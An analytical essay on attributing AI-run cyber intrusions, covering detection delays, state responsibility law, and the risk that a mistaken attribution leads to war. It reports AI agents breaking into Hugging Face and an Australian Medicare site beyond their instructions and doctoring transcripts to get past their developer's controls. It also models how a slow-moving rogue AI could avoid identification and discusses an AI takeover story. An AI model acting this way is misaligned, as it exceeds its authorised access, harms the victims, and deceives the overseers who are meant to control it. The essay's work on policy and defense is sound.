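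But the preparation took months. In June, a Binance employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with, and Binance noticed and replaced the machine. In September, the hackers got into a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On October 20, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. An operation that takes four hours to carry out may therefore still give defenders weeks to find the intruder. Knowing whom to expect did not help Binance much, since the theft succeeded even though the company counted 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

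After the transfers ended, the thieves still had to keep the money from being frozen. Binance's countermeasures led to the freezing of about $2.85 billion, and the Secret Service says it was working with the industry to freeze funds within minutes of the attack, before anybody had officially named a culprit. The thieves then moved the rest through about 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. An AI system that stole money to rent servers would likewise have to spend it before somebody blocked the payment. Blocking a payment requires knowing which wallet it came from, but not whether a person or a machine controls that wallet.

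The assumptions matter most for aims that take weeks, such as breaking into enough servers to run many copies or collecting the credentials needed to reach a well-protected target. With the 30-day delay, the chance of finishing unidentified is between 30 and 89 percent, depending on linkage. If traces took 122 days to come to light, the median for espionage intrusions, nobody would examine the first mistake until long after the six weeks were over, and the chance would be close to 100 percent. If a provider or developer spotted the activity within days, 300 or more operations could count toward identification, and the chance would fall to about 5 percent unless linkage were weak.

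Only a slow campaign has a good chance of remaining unidentified for several years. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for five years, which shows that human intruders can manage a long stay, at least where monitoring is poor. In the model, a system that limited itself to one operation a week would have a 22 to 86 percent chance of remaining unidentified for three years. But it would carry out only about 156 operations in that time, which a human team could also do. It would give up most of the expected advantage of speed and numbers, unless it could do the rest of its work on unmonitored machines.

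Identifying the attacker may also fail to stop a long campaign. In July 2025, police in Europe and the United States arrested two people connected with NoName057(16), issued seven arrest warrants and damaged the group's servers. Rottinger and colleagues note that the group was active again less than a week later and was concentrating more on critical infrastructure. An AI system with copies on many machines could recover in the same way, so its campaign could continue after investigators identified it, until they found the last copy.

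## How states assign responsibility, and what happens when no one ordered the attack

Once a government has identified an intruder, whether to name it publicly is a political decision. Florian Egloff and Max Smeets, who study cyber conflict, set out the considerations in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021). Officials need to understand the operation and the group behind it, but they must also consider relations with the accused country, what allies are doing, and the law. Egloff and Smeets conclude that more public attribution is not always better.

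### The decision to accuse someone

Officials often cannot show the evidence that makes them sure who carried out an attack. Dutch intelligence officers reportedly broke into the network of the Russian group APT29 in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera. A government that published a picture from such a camera would convince many people, but it would lose access to the camera. If it publishes only its conclusion, it keeps the source, but others have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

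An accusation is more credible when allies join it, but they may want to see the evidence first and may have other interests to protect. In July 2021, the United States and Britain blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers. The European Union, in its own statement that month, traced the hacking only to Chinese territory and urged China's authorities to act against it.

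The evidence a government needs also depends on what it wants to do. Technical details are enough to warn other potential victims. An indictment requires named people and evidence that can be used in court, while a private protest requires only enough evidence to show the other government that it has been caught.

With an AI-run intrusion, officials must also choose between naming a model, a company and a country. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. He directed his complaint at the company, contacting its chief executive, Sam Altman, the same day, according to the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026). Cory Alpert notes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nobody suggested Washington had ordered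 the intrusion.

International law barely specifies how much evidence an accuser must publish. Government lawyers in the United States and Britain have said that they have no legal duty to reveal any. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), Kristen Eichensehr argues that states should create such a duty, requiring public accusations against a state to include enough evidence for others to cross-check them. Security companies and other governments could then correct mistakes, and the record of what states do in cyberspace would become more reliable.

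A 2015 report by a group of government experts working under the United Nations says that accusations against states "should be substantiated", and that the fact that an attack came from a country's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. A second group's 2021 report adds that states should consider the technical details, scale and impact of an incident and its wider context, and should consult each other. Neither report sets a standard of proof or says who would judge whether an accuser had met it.

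Eichensehr's test would be hard to meet for an AI-run intrusion if the best evidence is in a developer's private logs, as it was in July 2026.

### When an act counts as a state's own

Lawyers use "attribution" in a narrower sense than investigators do, to mean treating somebody's conduct as the conduct of a state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for this in its articles on state responsibility (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on many of them as a statement of existing law.

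A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army and intelligence services, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. The conduct must also breach one of the state's obligations. This excludes some intrusions, because international law has no general ban on spying, and states disagree about whether entering a foreign network without causing damage violates sovereignty.

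The control test comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not hold the United States responsible for their abuses. That would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organized armed groups. The International Court rejected this as a general test of state responsibility in 2007, so a state can give hackers money and tools without being legally responsible for everything they do.

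An AI system complicates these rules because the rule on control covers "a person or group of persons", and an AI system is neither. The natural solution is to treat the system as equipment and ask who used it.

| Rule | A person directs the system | On the developer's machines, unintended | On computers no responsible party controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organs | Covers soldiers, spies and other officials | Covers a state agency that runs its own system | Could cover an agency that released the system |
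| Instructions, direction or control | Covers hackers working for a state | Normally covers nobody | Normally covers nobody |
| Later adoption | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Duty to stop harm, where binding | The state from whose territory the person works, once it knows | The developer's home state, once it knows | Each state where the machines stand, once it knows |
| National law | The person, perhaps also an employer | The developer | Whoever released the system or let it escape, if a court finds fault |

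Suppose a state hires a contractor to steal documents with AI agents, and one agent shuts down a hospital instead. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that effectively controls an operation remains responsible even if the people carrying it out ignore particular instructions. If the state gave only general and lawful instructions, it does not take on the risk that the people it instructed will carry them out unlawfully. The agent's disobedience would therefore not settle the dispute, which would be about how closely the state supervised the contractor.

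If a state's own army runs the agent, the state is even less likely to escape responsibility because the attack was an accident. The Commission's articles do not generally require intent, so the army's decision to run the system can make the state responsible for what follows. But some obligations do depend on purpose. For example, the ban on intervening in another state's affairs covers coercion, which is hard to do by mistake.

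The July intrusion falls outside the rule on direction and control for two reasons. OpenAI is a private company that, as far as anyone knows, was not acting for the United States, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Proof that a government controlled the company would not by itself show that anyone ordered the attack. A lawyer would have to look at earlier human conduct, such as the decision to run the test, the design of the test environment and the failure to stop after warnings.

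If an AI system copied itself from its developer's machines to rented servers in ten countries, none of those countries would have ordered or controlled its attacks. A victim state could not lawfully take countermeasures against any of them merely for hosting a server. Countermeasures are acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that the law permits in response to another state's breach, and a state that targets the wrong country is responsible for them. A state can plead necessity without showing that another state is at fault, but only if its action is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest.

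### The disputed duty to stop harm

A state may also have to stop attacks it did not order. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The court based this partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow "its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

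The Corfu Channel case is a useful precedent for attacks by unknown attackers, because the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without first establishing who laid the mines. The court inferred that Albania knew about the mines from circumstances such as its close watch on the channel, but refused to presume this knowledge just because the mines were in Albanian waters.

Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to computer networks. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regard it as binding there. The United States, Britain and Israel have said they do not see enough state practice to establish such a rule. The 2015 UN report includes it only among its voluntary norms. The 2021 report explains that, under this norm, a state that learns of harmful activity should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it, but is not expected to monitor everything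 on its territory.

Even a binding duty would hardly have applied to the United States in the Medicare case. The agent got in on June 18 and OpenAI says it noticed on August 11, so the US government had no obvious way to know in time. The case for holding a state responsible grows stronger after repeated incidents, because its government can then foresee more of them. It is disputed whether foreseeing them is enough, because the cyber norm refers to "knowingly" allowing harm. Under environmental law, states are expected to regulate dangerous activities in advance, but the Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only physical consequences.

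The US government would find it hard to claim that it lacked the power to act. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in mid-2026 it issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, which in effect disabled them for all customers. That power is relevant to what reasonable steps a government could take, but it does not amount to effective control of an attack.

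### What could still reach the developer

National computer-crime laws apply whether or not a government was behind the attack, but they usually require a guilty state of mind. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. One of its offenses covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional. OpenAI had told its models to hack but not, as the public broadcaster KQED put it, "to leave the building". The commentary *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* raises the possibility of criminal recklessness. A recklessness charge would fit the warnings OpenAI had before July better than a charge of deliberate hacking would, but it would be hard to bring under the federal statute.

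A victim can claim negligence even if no one intended the intrusion. It has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a loss the developer could have foreseen. Hugging Face could point to the cost of rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure. A developer would have a better defense if thieves had stolen its model, because their crime would come between the developer's carelessness and the damage, although a court might find the theft foreseeable too.

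Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the system didn't cause it.

### How authorities treated OpenAI

Fifteen American state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, were the first to act publicly. In a letter quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), they told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything related to the intrusion, including its use of other accounts and services. They also asked the company to stop such tests until it could show that the tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released",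 but MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach* points out that OpenAI never meant to release it. This difference would affect whether a court examined the sale of an unsafe product or the failure to contain a test.

*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, August 24, 2026) announced a subpoena for documents and data. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws. A state can use these laws, which were not written for hacking, to investigate whether a company's safety promises were true without having to show that anyone ordered an attack.

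California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition law and public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses.

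OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That argument may help OpenAI show that it behaved no worse than its competitors, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

The complaint contains allegations that no court has tested, including that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A loss of control need not involve an outside victim, so the figure is not a count of intrusions. Bonta also writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged the agents a day earlier, but the warnings in June matter more to a case built on foreseeability than who noticed the July attack first.

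White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes an intrusion in Australia as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent for figures on public spending on medicines. When the site blocked it, the agent found a way around the block, read files that were not public and wrote files to the server. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had accessed data from some US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

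Albanese promised "legal consequences" and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. Hall noted in September, in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, that nobody had yet taken such a case to court. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported that some Australian specialists called for charges. Its *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that a journalist asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and that he did not answer directly.

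The Australian government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case, including one to consider reforming criminal law. Tony Burke, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The reviewers suggested a "failure to prevent" offense for a company whose model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would have to show which precautions the company should have taken, but not that anyone intended an attack. Australia has had a similar offense for foreign bribery since 2024.

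### Duties to report

Australia learned who was responsible from OpenAI, which was slow to tell it. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the intrusion to OpenAI's discovery of it and another 30 before the company notified the government. OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox, and the agency that runs the site then took five days to alert Australia's cyber security center. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI apologized on September 29 and admitted it should have given notice sooner.

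Australia plans to penalise companies that do not report cyber incidents "rapidly". The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that the new laws are expected to start in 2027. A deadline of a few days would have removed most of the 30-day delay in reporting, but none of the 54 days before the incident was noticed. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

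Existing reporting duties may not cover a case like July's. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Its category for loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' doctored transcripts might qualify, but this could be disputed.

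The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act applies to models on the European market, so it is doubtful whether it covers an attack by a research model that OpenAI never released. Csernatoni and Pawlak, whose paper appeared days before the July intrusion, describe a wider gap in cybersecurity frameworks, which assume human adversaries, identifiable operators and attacks that proceed in sequence. They argue that autonomous systems strain all of these assumptions, and they recommend real-time monitoring, investment in AI defenses and less dependence on American models. Monitoring could help Europeans detect an attack earlier, but it would not establish whether anyone had ordered it.

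### "The AI did it" as a state's excuse

States already blame cyberattacks on people they say they do not control. In June 2017, Vladimir Putin denied that the Russian state hacked foreign elections but suggested that patriotic Russians might have done so on their own initiative. An AI system would be easier to blame, because nobody can arrest it or persuade it to testify against its operator. A state could also plausibly call the attack an accident, since the incidents of 2026 made such accidents widely known.

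How much it helps a state to say that no one ordered the attack depends on whose system it was. If the state's intelligence service ran the agent, the state would have to admit that, and the admission would make it responsible, although the excuse might persuade the victim to respond less harshly. Blaming a private company would be more useful, because the rules on direction and control would not then make the state responsible. But the state would be acknowledging that it knows about an attack from its territory, and the victim could ask it to stop the attack, preserve the company's records and open an investigation. If the state blames a system outside anyone's control, the victim could ask it to help switch off the machines.

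Whether anyone believes the excuse may depend more on politics than on evidence. Alpert writes that if the Medicare intruder had come from a Russian or Chinese entity, Australia "would rightfully assume" a deliberate political choice. He also argues that a hostile act from any source may no longer have a human decision behind it. If so, the assumption about Russia and China will sometimes be wrong. Prior experience can justify suspecting an adversary more than an ally, but it cannot replace an investigation.

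The claim itself is almost worthless as evidence, because a guilty state would make it as readily as an innocent one. Accusers can ask for something that is harder to supply if the claim is false. Take invented numbers, in which investigators give an accident a 10 percent chance. They ask for the complete record of the agent's instructions and actions, and estimate that a state would hand over a convincing one in half of all genuine accidents, but in only 5 percent of ordered attacks, since it would have to forge it. The odds of an accident then rise by a factor of

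P(convincing record | accident) / P(convincing record | ordered attack) = 0.5 / 0.05 = 10,

which brings the probability to about 53 percent. A refusal lowers it only to about 6 percent, because an innocent state may also want to protect military or commercial secrets.

Investigators could compare such a record with the victim's logs, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with their evidence in July. They could also check whether the developer had noticed a problem before anyone accused it, whether it shut the system down, and what happened to the stolen data. An agent trying to raise its test score has no use for a foreign ministry's cables, so if a spy agency is using them, the state at least welcomed the theft, even if it didn't intend it. If the state keeps the data and lets the agent continue, it may also have adopted the attack as its own, which would make it responsible even if the first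 intrusion was an accident.

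## Whether a wrong attribution could start a conflict between states

A government that feels sure a rival attacked it may retaliate without waiting for the rival's explanation. If the rival strikes back, an intrusion that no state ordered could lead to fighting between the two states. Strategists call a conflict catalytic when a third party sets it off by making one state appear to have attacked the other, and some stories about AI takeover give that role to an AI system. Fighting could also start if an AI agent did damage by accident and the victim blamed a familiar enemy.

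### What would have to go wrong

| What has to happen | What usually prevents it | What would make it likelier |
|---|---|---|
| An attack does serious harm | Most intrusions steal data or interrupt a service for a while | An attack on power, water or military systems |
| The victim settles on the wrong state | Other suspects, and contradictions in the evidence | A crisis with an obvious enemy |
| The victim is confident enough to act | Officials know that attackers can forge evidence | Fear of another attack within days |
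| The retaliation hurts | Governments can choose sanctions, indictments or quiet hacking instead | Deaths, or an intrusion into nuclear command systems |
| The accused state replies in kind | It can protest, or try to prove its innocence | It sees an attack on itself for no reason |

The chance that all five steps happen is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. For illustration, if each probability is 30 percent, the result is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If each is 70 percent, it is 0.7⁵, or about one in six. A crisis could raise all five probabilities together, so a long period of peace is a poor guide to the risk during a crisis.

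A state attacked in retaliation for something it did not do may be more likely to strike back than a guilty one. A guilty government knows why it was attacked and may consider the matter settled. An innocent one doesn't have that explanation, so it may see the accusation as a pretext. It has a true account that others could check, but needs time to present it.

### An idea from the Cold War

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, included catalytic war in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) among the ways a nuclear war might begin, along with accident, miscalculation and deliberate attack. In a catalytic war, a third country might, for example, fire a missile at an American city from a submarine and let Washington assume that it was Soviet. Many strategists thought the scheme unworkable. The third country would have needed a nuclear weapon and a way to disguise its origin, and the victim would have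 had to strike back without checking who had attacked.

Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to set off a chain of retaliation. A non-state group could do so by other means, which he considers increasingly accessible and plausible compared with acquiring a nuclear device. His summary for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, opens with a 2016 case in which the website AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister replied on Twitter that Israel should remember that Pakistan was a nuclear power too.

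The exchange went no further than words, and the Israeli defense ministry denied the story. A false attribution after a cyberattack would be harder to correct. Israel could say with authority whether it had made the threat, but a state accused of hacking has to convince its accuser that it did not order the attack. Johnson's argument is also mainly about how easily somebody could start the process. A minister's tweet in response to a fake threat is weak evidence of whether a government would launch missiles in response to a faked attack.

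### How sure a state has to be

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, describe a dilemma in which somebody steals the secret plans of a new fighter jet from an American contractor. The intrusion seems to have come from China, but other attackers could easily have made it look that way. The paper recommends retaliating only when the origin is clear, and then doing so forcefully.

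The formal version of the argument is their *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In this model, one of n possible attackers may get a chance to attack a defender and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may point to the right attacker, to the wrong one or to nobody, and chooses whom to punish, if anyone. Punishing a guilty attacker is worth y to the defender, and punishing an innocent one is worth y − 1. If the signal makes the defender believe with probability β that a particular attacker did it, the expected value of punishing that attacker is

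βy + (1 − β)(y − 1) = y − (1 − β),

so the defender retaliates when β is greater than 1 − y. A defender with y = 0.3 has to be more than 70 percent sure.

In the model, better detection can weaken deterrence. Suppose that the evidence points to state A in 100 attacks, of which A carried out 80 and state B 20. The defender is 80 percent sure each time that A is responsible, and punishes it. The defender then buys sensors that catch another 60 attacks by B, which used to go unnoticed and leave the same traces as A's. The evidence now points to A in 160 attacks, but A carried out only half of them. Because the defender is only 50 percent sure, it punishes nobody, and A can attack freely.

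Seeking more certainty can backfire too. Suppose 100 attacks look like A's and 75 of them are. A 75 percent chance of A's guilt is enough for the defender to punish A every time. A new forensic test then proves A's guilt in 20 of the cases and is inconclusive in the other 80. A carried out 55 of those 80, or 69 percent, which is just below the defender's threshold for punishment. The defender now punishes A for only 20 of its 75 attacks, but it also stops punishing A for the 25 that somebody else carried out. The test therefore weakens deterrence but reduces the risk of a war by mistake.

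According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, an attacker that becomes more aggressive draws suspicion away from other potential attackers, who then become bolder. In this model, an AI system that does not fear punishment would be a very aggressive attacker. If governments seriously suspect it, they are less likely to strike an innocent state, but states that do attack can also avoid blame more easily. If governments don't consider it at all, its attacks add to their suspicion of the states they already distrust.

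Baliga and colleagues find that a defender deters attacks better if it commits to a retaliation policy in advance, but that it should not promise to retaliate more after every kind of signal. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that hitting back after every attack risks punishing the wrong party and could escalate into a catastrophic conflict. Their formal model does not include any response to the defender's retaliation from the party it hits.

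A model of blame by Benjamin Edwards, Alexander Furnas, Stephanie Forrest and Robert Axelrod (2017) starts from a different uncertainty, whether the hackers acted for their government. Investigators can often trace the area an attack came from but find this much harder to determine, according to the University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* In the model, the victim also has to consider whether blame would hurt the attacker. Accusing a state that has nothing to lose achieves little and exposes the victim's weakness, so it can be rational to tolerate an attack even when the victim knows who did it. The model also includes accidents and attacks by outsiders, which can break a stable peace if the victim blames a state that did nothing.

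### A worked example

In the earlier example, investigators weighed state A, state B and an AI system acting alone. How guilty A looked depended on how seriously they had taken the AI system as a suspect from the start.

Suppose the victim is considering a military strike on state A, which has nuclear weapons. Striking A has a value of 10 units if A is guilty, because it discourages further attacks, and a value of minus 90 if A is innocent. Doing nothing has a value of zero. The strike then has a positive expected value only if the victim is more than 90 percent sure that A is guilty.

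| How investigators treated the AI system | Probability that A is guilty | Expected value of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 94% | 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 90 = +4 |
| Given a 5 percent chance at the start | 88% | 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 90 = −2 |
| Given a 20 percent chance at the start | 71% | 0.71 × 10 − 0.29 × 90 = −19 |

Leaving out a suspect that seemed unlikely can be enough to make a state strike when it would otherwise have held back, even if the investigators did everything else correctly.

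The victim can also wait. Suppose that another week of investigation has a 50 percent chance of establishing for certain whether A did it. At 94 percent, a strike today is worth 4 units. If the victim learns the truth, it strikes only if A is guilty, which is worth 0.94 × 10 = 9.4 units on average. If it learns nothing, a strike is still worth 4 units. Leaving aside any harm from the delay, waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 9.4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.7 units, so the victim should wait unless a week's delay would do it more than 2.7 units of harm.

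Whether a wrong attribution starts a conflict depends on what officials expect to happen next. In RAND's exercises about a cyberattack on American cities, Smith and colleagues found that players who did not know whether more attacks were coming leaned towards more aggressive responses. An AI system that attacked in waves would pressure officials to act before they knew enough.

A milder response requires less certainty about who attacked. If the victim gains 3 units by sanctioning a guilty state and loses 3 by sanctioning an innocent one, it needs to be only a little more than 50 percent sure. Governments will probably make more mistakes with sanctions than with missiles, but a wrongly sanctioned state has less reason to go to war.

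### How states have reacted so far

Governments have mostly responded to cyberattacks with measures short of force. In the early 2000s, in the intrusions known as Titan Rain, hackers stole Army helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and schematics of a NASA Mars orbiter from American networks. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* puts this down to the difficulty of attribution. That is probably only part of the reason, because states seldom answer spying with force even when they know who the spies are. The United States and its allies knew who was behind NotPetya, which caused far more damage than most peacetime military incidents, but they limited their public response to accusations, sanctions and indictments.

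Other governments have gone a little further. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in September 2022 after blaming it for a cyberattack on government services. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found 110 cyber incidents, belonging to 45 disputes, between long-standing rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had any incident, and the attacks were mostly mild. The data predate AI agents and include only incidents that somebody noticed and connected to a state. Still, they suggest that rivals can hack each other for years without going to war.

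Experiments help explain the restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) presented Americans with different kinds of attack, including cyber and conventional ones, that did comparable damage. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they judged the damage just as great. Schneider also examined six wargames at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, the players held back their own cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun, and across the games they were reluctant to answer enemy cyberattacks with force.

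A later series by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer was larger, with 580 players, and less reassuring. Teams managed a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Some learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, and others received a cyber weapon that could attack the other side's. Vulnerable teams did not generally rush to use nuclear weapons first, but some wanted to automate launch decisions or delegate them to lower commanders, which would leave less time to question an attribution. Teams with the cyber weapon were inclined to use it.

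None of these studies was designed to test what happens after a mistaken accusation. This matters little for predicting the victim's decision, because whatever restrains a government that is certain who attacked it should do so whether or not it is right. It matters more for predicting the accused state's response. The accused states in the historical record had mostly done the hacking, so the record cannot show how an innocent state would react to a damaging reprisal.

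The restraint may also depend on people seeing cyberattacks as separate from violence. The attack in RAND's scenario was deadly, and players who blamed China for it called it an act of war. The usual restraint might not apply if an AI system killed people through hacked machines.

### Two ways the restraint could fail

In February 1998, as the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq over its obstruction of weapons inspectors, intruders began breaking into Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps computers through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. At least eleven attacks followed the same pattern, and some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. American officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called it the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. About three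 weeks later, the investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in California, whom an 18-year-old in Israel had been coaching.

Nobody in this case was trying to start a war. Officials suspected the wrong party without any forged evidence, because they already had an enemy in mind and the timing of the intrusions and the route of the traffic fitted. The suspicion went no further because the intruders did little damage and the investigators had three weeks. If the same intrusions had grounded aircraft or stopped supplies during a bombing campaign, Washington would have had a stronger reason to respond and less time to discover that the intruders were teenagers. An AI system looking for computing power could stumble into a military network in the same way.

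James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has studied intrusions for which even a few days would be too long to wait for attribution. In a 2018 article on what he calls entanglement, he notes that nuclear and conventional forces share some warning and communication systems. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both nuclear and conventional missile launches. A rival might interfere with them to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and the United States might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton argued in a later article that hacking makes the problem worse, because a victim who finds foreign software in such a network cannot easily tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage.

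The 2018 American nuclear policy review explicitly left open a nuclear response to major non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. The victim of such an attack could also easily blame the wrong culprit, since very few states have a motive to attack those systems. If an AI system got into one while collecting passwords, the victim would not be able to see that it had no military purpose. Johnson, writing in War on the Rocks, expects faster decisions, vulnerable networks and disinformation to open new paths to unintended nuclear escalation.

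Almost all the evidence of restraint comes from attacks that left governments weeks or months to think. The case for optimism is therefore weakest for the few systems where a government might believe it has only minutes.

### AI systems as the hidden party

In Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a misaligned AI system called U3 escapes its developer's control, engineers a war between the United States and China, and then releases biological weapons. U3 has to deceive both governments, but only for a short time, because afterwards it no longer matters whether they discover who was behind the war. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that governments would be deceived, but it does show that such a plan needs little anonymity if its last step is quick and irreversible.

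RAND tested people's reactions to a simulated attack in four sessions in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first half of the exercise, they did not know who had carried out the attack. In the second half, set one week later, the organizers told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through networks around the world.

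The organizers assumed that the government would find the right culprit within about a week, so the players never had to face the consequences of a wrong attribution. Finding the culprit took roughly that long in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, where the agents weren't trying to frame anybody. Nobody played China, so the sessions could not show how Beijing would have responded to an accusation or a strike.

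The players asked for a reliable way to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. They also worried that other states would take advantage of the confusion, and asked for means to deter them. Acting on that fear could add to the danger, because China might mistake US forces moved to deter another state for the start of a reprisal.

### Whether an AI system would want such a war

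A war between the United States and China would endanger most of what an AI system needs to run. Power stations, data centers and cables would be obvious targets. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced processors, and the island is the most likely place for such a war to begin. An AI system that could not build and repair machines itself would also depend on the people who do this work now. If it valued its own survival or had plans that needed computing power, it would have good reasons to prevent a large war.

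Those reasons would no longer apply if the system already had robots, factories and power supplies that did not depend on people. They would also be weaker for a system with little to lose. One that expected its developer to find and delete every copy of it within days might accept an enormous risk for a small chance of survival.

A rogue AI system could benefit from distrust between states even without a war. Players in RAND's game thought that mobilizing against China would rule out China's help against such a system. To prevent that cooperation, the system would only need the two governments to suspect each other for a few weeks while it copied itself to more machines. The confrontation could also push both countries to give AI systems more military tasks and to skip safety checks.

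Even this more modest plan is very risky, because nobody can reliably keep a confrontation between nuclear powers small. Governments in a crisis watch their networks more closely and may disconnect important ones from the internet, so a system trying to avoid notice could find it harder to operate. A system that can wait would usually be safer if it avoided causing alarm.

The argument about motives applies only to systems that think this far ahead. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were trying to get better test scores and showed no sign of considering international politics. Such an agent could cause a crisis by doing damage it neither intended nor understood. On present evidence, an accident like Solar Sunrise seems more likely than a plot like U3's.

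### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Players in a RAND game wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI agents in place before they needed it. On September 21, ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reported that the US had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to it at their summit in Washington. In the versions quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese text used "AI incidents".

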